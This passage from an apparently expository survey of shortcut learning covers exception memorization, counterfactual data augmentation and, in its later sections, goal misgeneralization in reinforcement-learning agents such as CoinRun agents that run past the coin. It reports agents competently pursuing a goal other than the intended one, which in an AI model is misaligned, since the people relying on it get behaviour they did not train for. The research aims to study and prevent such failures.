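The theorem applies only if the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d, where d is the input length. It also describes only one moment in training, so the network might still learn XOR later. For a fixed share of exceptions, the evidence is limited to simulations and an analysis of a single idealized neuron. In simulations with d = 100 and enough exceptions, several neurons started responding to XOR after about 500 steps, while the response to the third entry shrank but never disappeared. In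 the idealized analysis, the response to XOR grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of examples that are not exceptions. This rate is 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%.

The share of exceptions does not by itself determine which feature a network learns. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, construct data in which a simple shortcut always gives the right label, while an XOR feature gives the right label in most examples and the wrong one in a small group. They scale the XOR inputs so that the small group's contribution to the gradient for XOR exactly cancels that of the other examples. A simple network trained on all the data learns the shortcut and never learns XOR. When they remove the small group, which can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the data, both features fit every remaining label, but the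 network comes to rely almost entirely on XOR. This shows that a few examples can determine which feature training selects, and that training doesn't always favor the simpler of two features that fit every label. Because they chose the scaling to produce this result, it doesn't show how often real data behave this way.

### Memorizing the exceptions

In the parity and XOR experiments, the network saw fresh examples at every step, so it could lower its loss on the exceptions only by learning something general about them. Most training repeats the same examples many times, so a network can classify most photographs by their background and memorize each of the few ducks in forests from accidental details, such as the shape of a branch.

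In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a model on inputs with an intended feature and a stronger spurious one that was right 90% of the time. When the inputs contained only these two features, the model learned the spurious one first, then shifted to the intended one to fit the exceptions, and did well on new data. When they added random noise that was different in every example, the model used the noise to memorize the exceptions. Its training loss went to zero, which left no gradient to push it towards the intended feature, and it got new exceptions wrong. They compare memorizing the exceptions to the way Ptolemy's astronomy kept the Earth at the centre and explained the planets' odd movements with extra circles.

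This can also happen in models with fewer weights than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found it in logistic regression with 300 weights and 1,000 examples. The inputs were an intended feature of size 1 that was always right, a spurious feature of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 noise values. The trained model got every training example right. On new data, it was right about 90% of the time when the two features agreed and about 30% of the time when they didn't.

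With enough noise values per example, the model can correct its exceptions while hardly changing the margins of other examples. Suppose we multiply each exception's noise values by its label, sum the results over all the exceptions, and add that sum to the weights. Each exception's margin then rises in proportion to the number of noise values, because the sum includes its own noise. The other examples' margins move up or down at random, by an amount that grows only with the square root of that number.

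In the two-weight model, the max-margin classifier ignored the spurious feature, and training was merely slow to reach it. Puli and colleagues prove that with few enough exceptions, enough noise and a large enough spurious feature, the max-margin classifier itself relies more on the spurious feature than on the intended one, so more training would not help. This happens because using the spurious feature and the noise together takes smaller weights than using the intended feature. They propose changing the loss to penalize margins that are too large as well as those that are too small. In the two-weight model, b is half the difference between the two groups' margins, so a loss that made all margins equal would bring b to zero.

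Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related way the same failure can happen when the intended feature is complicated, like the shape of a handwritten digit. Fitting many digits by shape takes larger weights than fitting a few, probably because a larger collection contains more oddly shaped digits. So the smallest weights that fit all the examples use the spurious feature for the majority and the digit's shape mainly for the exceptions.

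There is some evidence of memorization in larger networks too. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and compared its accuracy on the training photographs with its accuracy on new ones:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
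| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

The gap of about 12 points for the mismatched birds is what we would expect if the network had memorized some of them. When You and colleagues switched off up to three neurons, training accuracy changed by as much as 12 points on the mismatched groups, but by at most about 2 points on the matched ones. This could be partly because a group that the network gets right only half the time probably has more borderline cases, where any disturbance could change the prediction. But test accuracy on the same groups stayed fairly stable, as we would expect if those neurons stored memories of particular training photographs. Memorization still explains only part of the network's behavior, since it got more than half of the landbirds on water wrong even in training.

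### The size of the steps

The *learning rate*, which sets the size of the gradient steps, also affects whether a network memorizes the exceptions in its data or learns from them. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on datasets including parity data, coloured digits, photographs of celebrities and Waterbirds. Across these datasets, networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on the spurious feature, until the steps became so large that training broke down.

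Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make a network's scores grow quickly, so while it still follows the spurious feature it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. In the two-feature example, if a model uses only the background and 5% of the examples are exceptions, the exceptions account for 18% of the total loss when the scores are ±1 and more than 97% when they are ±5. The exceptions then dominate the gradient and disrupt whatever the network was using to read the spurious feature. (A designer can get a similar effect by giving the exceptions more weight in the loss.) With small steps, they suggest, the exceptions never dominate the gradient in this way, so the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions.

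In support, they report that the networks that did best on balanced test data were those in which exceptions had at some point made up the largest share of the loss. This is a correlation across training runs, and they say their account is far from a complete explanation.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found a similar effect of randomness in the steps. Their networks, which classified coloured digits, learned the colour before the digit. Computing each step from a smaller batch of examples, which makes the steps more erratic, reduced the reliance on colour. Adding random noise to the images increased that reliance, which fits Bayat and colleagues' account, since a network can use the noise to memorize examples. Li and colleagues explain both effects with a theory in which examples compete to train one of two separate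 parts of the network. The theory assumes that these parts already exist and uses squared error instead of the logistic loss.

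## Counterfactual data augmentation

A designer whose training data has too few exceptions to a correlation can make more by copying examples and changing one feature in each copy. This method is called *counterfactual data augmentation*. Most of the research on it concerns text, because rewriting a few words is easier than changing the background of an image.

Take a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. The intended feature is the reviewer's opinion. If most horror films in the training data got bad reviews, the word "horror" is a spurious feature. A designer can edit a bad review of a horror film in two ways:

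| | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A dull horror film with a wooden cast | Negative |
| Label-flipping edit | A gripping horror film with a superb cast | Positive |
| Label-preserving edit | A dull romance with a wooden cast | Negative |

A label-flipping edit changes the intended feature, and a label-preserving edit changes the spurious one. Either edit reverses whether the two features agree, so an example in which they agree yields a copy in which they disagree, and vice versa. If the designer adds an edited copy of every example, the features agree in exactly half of the enlarged data, whatever the proportion was before. This balance removes the incentive to use the spurious feature.

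The two kinds of edit require different knowledge. An edit that preserves the label requires the designer to name the spurious feature, and it balances only that feature. If horror reviews also tend to mention blood, "blood" still predicts a bad review. To flip the label, the editor has to find everything in the text that expresses the opinion. The editor doesn't need to know the spurious features, because every word left unchanged now appears once with each label.

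Programs can make label-preserving edits when a short list of words captures the spurious feature. In 2018 Lu and colleagues swapped gendered words, for example adding a copy of "the doctor ran because he is late" with "she" in place of "he". *CoCoGEC* (2026) similarly edits training data for grammar-correction programs, changing the context around a mistake without adding new mistakes. Developers also edit the preference data they use to fine-tune language models.

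### Human editors

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to make label-flipping edits. The workers had to make a film review fit the opposite label, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. Some replaced adjectives, some added sarcastic quotation marks, and some changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The experimenters rejected about 2% of the revisions and ended up with 1,707 revised reviews for training and 488 for testing. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that weighs individual words and of BERT, a network that had already trained on a large body of text:

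| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

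The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than chance on revised ones. It had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, and the editors had left both words in place. Training on both original and revised reviews removed these associations. Adding the 1,700 revised reviews raised its accuracy on revised reviews by 36 points, while training on eleven times as many original reviews raised it by only 10.

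Some of that gain could come from learning the editors' habits, since the test reviews came from the same editors. BERT could distinguish original from revised reviews with 77% accuracy, so the editing left traces. But training on both sets also helped on text that nobody had edited. BERT trained on 1,700 original and 1,700 revised reviews did better than BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews when tested on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%).

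Kaushik and colleagues also tested *natural language inference*, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, a network that saw only the hypotheses got 69% right, even though the label is supposed to depend on how the two sentences relate. Workers revised only the premise or only the hypothesis, producing 6,664 new training pairs. A network trained only on the hypotheses of these revised pairs did no better than always guessing the most common label.

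Replacing most of BERT's 8,300 ordinary training pairs with revised ones raised its accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. A model usually loses a little accuracy like this when it ignores a spurious pattern that the test data still contain.

### Why the edits work

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on a small linear model. Suppose that a film's budget, z, affects both the opinion in a review, x₁, and the film's genre, x₂, and that the label depends only on the opinion:

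x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃.

Here z and the u's are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The general version lets the coefficients and variances differ. Least-squares regression on x₁ and x₂ gives the opinion a weight of 1 and the genre a weight of 0, even though genre and label are correlated. So in this model, correlation with the label isn't enough to make a spurious feature useful.

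If the opinion is measured with noise of variance v, the regression weights become 3/(3 + 2v) for the opinion and v/(3 + 2v) for the genre. With v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as v grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Genre is now useful because it carries information about the budget, and so about the part of the opinion obscured by the noise. The words of a review don't have this measurement noise, but a network trained on limited data interprets them imperfectly, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that this has a similar effect.

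A label-flipping edit sets the opinion without regard to the budget. Genre is then uncorrelated with opinion and doesn't help predict the label, so its weight is zero however large v is. Kaushik and colleagues also consider the reverse case, where the reviewer's opinion is the label and causes the words. Both features then get some weight even without measurement noise, and the editor must write what the same reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion. These edits also bring the spurious feature's weight to zero.

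If the edited words correspond to x₁, scrambling them in the training data should make a classifier rely more on the rest of the text and do especially badly on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words with random ones. When they replaced all the words that editors had changed, a linear classifier lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. When they replaced all the other words instead, it lost about 10 points on film reviews and gained 1.5 on Yelp. The pattern did not appear when automatic methods for finding what a network attends to chose the words. Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative, and it assumes that a text divides neatly into intended and spurious parts.

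### Edits that miss part of the intended feature

Everything an editor leaves unchanged gets balanced across the labels, including parts of the intended feature that the editor could have changed. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example whose premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor can turn the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, so a simple classifier trained on this pair learns to use the verb but not the number, and will misclassify a hypothesis that says three children are eating.

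Their linear example shows when counterfactual augmentation does more harm than good. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times a fixed mean, plus noise of variance 1. The squared means of the intended features add up to 1, and so do those of the spurious features. Least squares on unedited data gives every feature a weight of one third of its mean. The ideal model gives each intended feature a weight of half its mean and each spurious feature a weight of zero. Training on the edited data produces this model if the edits move every intended feature to the mean of the opposite class. If the edits move only some of the intended features, the others get zero weight, as the spurious features do.

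Let k be the edited features' share of the sum of the intended features' squared means. We can measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the ideal model's, on new data where the spurious features are uninformative. The error is 1/6 without editing and 1/2 − k/(1 + k) with it, so editing with k = 0.25 raises the error from 0.17 to 0.30. Joshi and He state that partial editing is worse than none whenever k is below about 0.77, but under their assumptions the threshold is 1/2. At k = 0.6, for instance, editing lowers the error to 0.125.

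They then sorted the human edits of SNLI pairs by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns give accuracy on different types of edited pairs:

| Training pairs | Swapped words | Insertions | Changed numbers | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
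| Swapped words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on swapped words or insertions helped with the same type of edit and hurt with the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category that overlaps with the others, did less damage. However, in a similar experiment on yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on swapped words improved accuracy on every type of edit tested.

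Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs and increased the number of edit types, which raised accuracy on a different inference dataset. But collecting more human edits helped less than collecting more ordinary pairs, and beyond about 2,000 examples the ordinary pairs gave better results. They suspect that workers reuse the same few kinds of edit, while additional ordinary pairs continue to add variety.

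Human edits balance the words that the editor keeps, but the words that the editor adds can introduce or strengthen spurious correlations. In ordinary SNLI pairs, a hypothesis containing "no" or "not" is usually a contradiction. Inserting "not" is an easy way to turn a true hypothesis into a contradiction, and in the edited data, hypotheses with negation words were contradictions even more often. Training on the edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on test pairs where a negation word appears without a contradiction.

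### Editors who guess the context

Label-preserving edits can fail even when the designer has correctly identified the spurious feature. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends on the review's content, and whether the reviewer liked the product is spurious. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write in a positive tone if they liked the product and a negative tone if they didn't. The rest are sarcastic and write in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like.

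An editor who sees a helpful review with a positive tone has to write the version with the opposite sentiment. The reviewer was most likely sincere and liked the product, so the editor writes a negative version and keeps the label "helpful". This guess is right 90% of the time. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the opposite sentiment would have produced a neutral review, which the editor never writes. Training then pushes the classifier to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but doesn't stop it from treating neutral reviews differently.

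In this example, the gap closes if the training data already contain neutral reviews. Only sarcastic reviewers who liked the product write those, so the editor would correctly turn them into positive ones. Mouli and colleagues use a separate linear example to prove that, in general, guessing can leave the model dependent on the spurious feature. They propose that editors consider every likely context, for instance by working from a list of suggestions.

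### Language models as editors

Language models make edits much more cheaply than people do. To make the edits more varied, *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) retrieves sentences of the opposite sentiment from a large collection of reviews and gives words from them to GPT-3, an early language model, to work with. One reviewer had advised people not to watch a film unless they liked "such a low class torture". GPT-3 alone changed this to "watch it unless you don't like such a high class torture", but with the retrieved words it recommended the film to anyone who likes "such a high class production". On a second collection of film reviews, a classifier trained with these edits reached 90.8%, compared with 88.2% with human edits and 84.6% with no edits.

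Newer models still often fail to flip the label. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 90 people read edits by five language models and chose the label that fitted best. They judged that between 42% and 73% of the edits to film reviews had changed the sentiment, depending on the model and the prompting method. The range was 62% to 87% for news topics, and every edit succeeded for inference pairs. A failed edit is worse than a missing one, because training on a review that is still negative but now labelled "positive" lowers the weight on the opinion.

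Designers can use another language model to filter out failed edits, but even the judge models closest to the human verdicts differed from them by about 23 percentage points on average. On film reviews, the judge models usually counted more successful flips than people did. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the edits.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model edit a text to change the label a BERT classifier gives it. If the label stays the same, the language model receives feedback, such as which words influenced the classifier most, and revises the edit. Without feedback, the edits changed the label for 58% to 92% of film reviews and 16% to 42% of news articles. Feedback raised these figures to at least 96% and 73%. Training on the edits also improved accuracy on texts edited by people.

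This measure of success is risky, however, because the prediction can change while the opinion stays the same. If the classifier relies on genre, the language model could succeed by changing "horror" to "romance" and leaving the complaints in place. The copy would then get the label "positive", and training on it would strengthen the shortcut.

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) analyses what happens when an editor changes the wrong part of a text. Suppose the label is for a beer's smell, and the review reads "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." If the editor makes the taste sound bad and flips the label, the edited copy reinforces the link between taste and the smell label. But if the editor replaces the remark about taste with a complaint about the smell, the edit can still help despite being in the wrong place, because the new words describe the smell.

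Restricting where an editor can write is one way to control what it adds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) selected SNLI hypotheses containing phrases that predicted the label, such as "nobody is", which appeared only in contradictions. GPT-5-mini rewrote the premises to fit a different label and left the hypotheses unchanged. Two judge models had to approve each edit. Exactly half of the resulting test pairs containing "nobody is" were contradictions.

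After Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small network on such pairs, it got both the original and its edited copy right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when half of the fine-tuning data were ordinary pairs. The test edits came from the same procedure as the training edits, so the result doesn't show how the network would handle other kinds of change. The procedure also never produces a pair labeled "neutral", so any trace of GPT-5-mini's style in a premise is a clue that the answer isn't neutral.

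*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested edits made by language models in several languages. Training on these edits generally made news-topic classifiers more robust, but it tended to make natural language inference classifiers less robust, most consistently in English.

### Spurious features that nobody edited

Editing one spurious feature at a time protects a model against relying on that feature, but the model may switch to another. Training on many different spurious patterns would be more useful if it taught a model to resist patterns it had never seen. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, using models that answer multiple-choice questions about images.

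Yang and colleagues began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. A typical error would be to say that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining brightly. For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, a label-preserving edit because the correct answer stays the same. The team kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

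The 15 models tested all date from early 2025 or before. None scored above 37.9% on the 124 original images, where random guessing would score 40.7%. The low scores are partly due to selection, since every question was one GPT-4o had got wrong. On the generated images with misleading features, the best model scored 51.5%. The same models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on some of the correlations and tested them on others:

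| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

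Training on the generated images roughly doubled both models' accuracy on correlations absent from their training data. Each test used only about 25 original images, but the gains are too large to be noise and were similar on the generated test images. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene.

The models could also have learned a simpler rule, which is to avoid the obvious answer, because the answer that the prominent object suggests is wrong in every misleading image. That rule would carry over to unseen correlations but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a sign that some of the models' earlier accuracy on these questions had come from shortcuts. Mixing in ordinary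 questions reduced the drop to 9 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen and kept much of the gain, which suggests that the models learned more than to avoid the obvious answer. Label-flipping edits, such as the same umbrella in actual rain, would help to distinguish models that follow this rule from models that look at the whole scene, because only the rule would give the wrong answer.

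## Varying the training environments of reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* acts in a simulated world, and some of its actions earn *reward*, a number that measures success. The agent's *policy* is the function that chooses an action in each situation. The agent's *return* is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. The designer has no labelled examples to edit, so a designer who wants to separate two features has to change the worlds, or *levels*, in which the agent trains.

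The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the agent gets it, dies or has taken 1,000 steps. A program can generate as many levels as the designer wants, but the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward in every level.

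### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, something other than what earned it reward in training. Langosco and colleagues count an agent that dies or gets stuck separately, as a failure of capability.

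Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's recorded movements, one in which the agent maximizes some reward and one in which it is a device with fixed reactions to what it observes. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the true reward but its movements are more probable under the first explanation.

The 100,000 training levels varied only in ways that helped the agent learn to run and jump. Langosco and colleagues then varied the coin's position too, training more agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often at test, and higher percentages reduced misses further.

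Even an agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The agents trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this, so it may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues found almost no such influence in a replication with a different training algorithm. Their original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

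Shah and colleagues also varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere. Similar variation worked less well when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agents still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large.

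Training may need to vary something other than an object's position, such as whether a threat is present. In another game by Shah and colleagues, agents earn reward for apples, lose it when monsters catch them, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained for 25 steps at a time almost always had monsters around. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Training for 100 steps at a time fixed this, because the agents then met situations without monsters.

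### What the wrong goal costs

We can estimate how strongly a few randomly placed coins favour the intended goal. Suppose that the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, and that an agent heading for the end misses it in half of these. The agent then loses 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the possible return. Half is realistic, since Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a simple *CoinRun* policy that always moves right, with random jumps, got a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time.

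A 1% loss may be enough once an agent reliably reaches the end of ordinary levels, because it can then improve only in the separating levels. The accidental hits also help, since they give training some successes to reinforce. But if the agent still dies in many levels, learning to survive can raise its return by much more than 1%, and the advantage of following the coin is harder to detect among the random variation in returns.

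The replication tested something different. Shah and colleagues chose coin positions in steps of 10%, so with a range of 20% the coin was presumably at the very end in only a third of the levels. By the same arithmetic, an end-seeking agent that missed half of the other coins would lose about 33% of its return. Their result shows that small but frequent changes in the coin's position are enough, whereas Langosco and colleagues showed that infrequent changes are enough if the coin can move anywhere.

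### Choosing levels by regret

Designers who don't know which feature to vary can have a program look for levels in which the agent does badly. Low return alone is a poor guide, since a search for it would also turn up levels that no agent could complete. A better measure is *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's. For a policy π in a level θ, with V for expected return,

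G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. If the coin is worth 1, an end-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and about 0.5 in separating ones. In an impossible level every policy gets 0, so the regret is 0 as well.

A level designer that looks for high regret will therefore choose separating levels as long as the agent ignores the coin. If this raises their share of training from 2% to 50%, pursuing the wrong goal reduces the agent's return by 25% instead of 1%. When the agent learns to get the coin, its regret in these levels falls and the designer chooses other levels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, credits the formal version of this approach to PAIRED, a 2020 system in which one program designs levels for two competing agents. PAIRED estimates regret as the difference between the two agents'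 returns.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove two theorems about why this should help. Because real training only gets close to the best possible result, they assume it finds a policy within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem concerns training on a fixed mix of levels. If the share of levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one is no more than ε, a policy that perfectly follows the wrong goal can be close enough to the best to count as a success. Training could therefore produce this policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. If a share β of levels separates the goals after training, and following the wrong goal lowers the return by more than C in each, the policy falls short of the best by more than βC.

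The second theorem concerns *minimax regret*, which means minimizing the agent's regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for it. A policy that can observe the whole level could act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training. It therefore cannot lose more than ε by following the wrong goal, however rare the separating levels were originally.

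This guarantee covers only levels that the designer program can produce, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases, and finding more of them would then strengthen the wrong goal.

They tested the idea in three mazes, where the agent is a mouse:

| Maze | Levels where the goals mostly agree | Separating levels | Share of separating levels needed in a fixed mix |
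|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third maze, agents earn reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In an earlier version by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained with many chests went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even when half the keys were useless.

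Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training on a fixed mix with two regret-based methods. One stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best achievable return. The experimenters tried the highest return the agent had got in that level and, separately, the exact maximum, which they could calculate because the mazes are simple.

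In the first maze, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the levels were separating levels, a tenth of the share needed with the fixed mix. ACCEL with the exact maximum succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The other combinations failed when separating levels were too rare. A method that replays levels can only replay those it has already sampled, and the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that did this, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even with no separating levels in the original mix.

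More worryingly, ACCEL did worse than the fixed mix in keys and chests when it used the agent's own best return to estimate the maximum return. Separating levels contain few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance. The estimated maximum was therefore too low and the estimated regret was small, so ACCEL did not favour the levels the agent most needed. This kind of estimate works only if the agent sometimes does well by chance, as it does in CoinRun.

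### Separating levels without reward

All these methods give the agent the true reward in separating levels. Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE, an algorithm for "concept extrapolation" (extending learned concepts to new environments), which uses such levels without any reward. The agent first trained with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, and ACE used recordings of the first 50 steps in each level to construct two guesses about what the original reward had been for. One guess corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

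The agent could then show a person one typical image of success for each guess and ask which was right. After receiving this single bit of information, it trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen guess as its reward. A "prudent" version asked nobody and maximized the average of the two guesses. Armstrong and colleagues tested the policies on 50,000 levels with moved coins:

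| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always move right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent's small lead over the simplest policy could come just from avoiding monsters, while the ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin that the standard agent ignored. But the ACE agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, which would show how much better the ACE agent could have done. The ACE agent also had extra training on moved-coin levels, which the standard agent had never encountered. Armstrong worked at the company Aligned AI Limited. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it forms its guesses.

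The human's choice between the two guesses serves the same purpose as the label of the single cow in the desert, and it works only if one of the guesses is right.

### Language-model agents

Developers now train language models as agents that use software tools, and several papers report that more varied training environments help. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four kinds of task rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978. The gains were largest up to 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) found steady gains up to 75 environments but less benefit from the last ten, perhaps because they overlapped with earlier ones. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments improved a model's mathematics more than training on 25,000 real programming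 problems did, although none of the four environments was about mathematics.

How well agents generalize also depends on the kind of environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, prepared models well even for realistic tasks. It suggests that training preserves performance elsewhere when the environment requires agents to track a lot of information and make long plans, but calls its evidence indicative. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, warns that agents trained in environments that are too similar may learn surface patterns instead of general skills.

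*SPADE* (2026) applies regret to language models. A language model writes environments for an agent and earns reward for the difference between the agent's average return with and without a hint. A large difference means that the task is possible but the agent can't yet do it without the hint. This could avoid the problem with keys and chests, because the agent doesn't have to succeed by accident before the designer can detect regret. A hint that made the intended goal clear might also expose an agent that was pursuing the wrong one. But the model that writes the environments also writes the hints, so a bad hint can make a solvable task look impossible.

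These results measure how often agents succeed, and an agent can succeed more often by becoming more skilled, without any change in its goal. Adding environments also doesn't separate two goals that agree in all of them, just as 100,000 CoinRun levels didn't. An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does bear on goals. An agent moving around a grid always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but keys that served no purpose also affected its behaviour, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in the games described in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin to illustrate goal misgeneralization.

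### Goals that moved coins don't separate

An agent that gets coins wherever they are is not simply heading for the end of the level. But its goal could still be to reach anything that shares the coin's location, such as a yellow object or whatever ends the level.

An agent that misses the coin and runs to the end of the level might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to look for the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right. However, the training method also trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, and its prediction was highest just before the agent passed the wall. The coin made no noticeable difference to the critic's predictions, so the same training had taught the two networks to respond to different things, neither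 of which was the coin.

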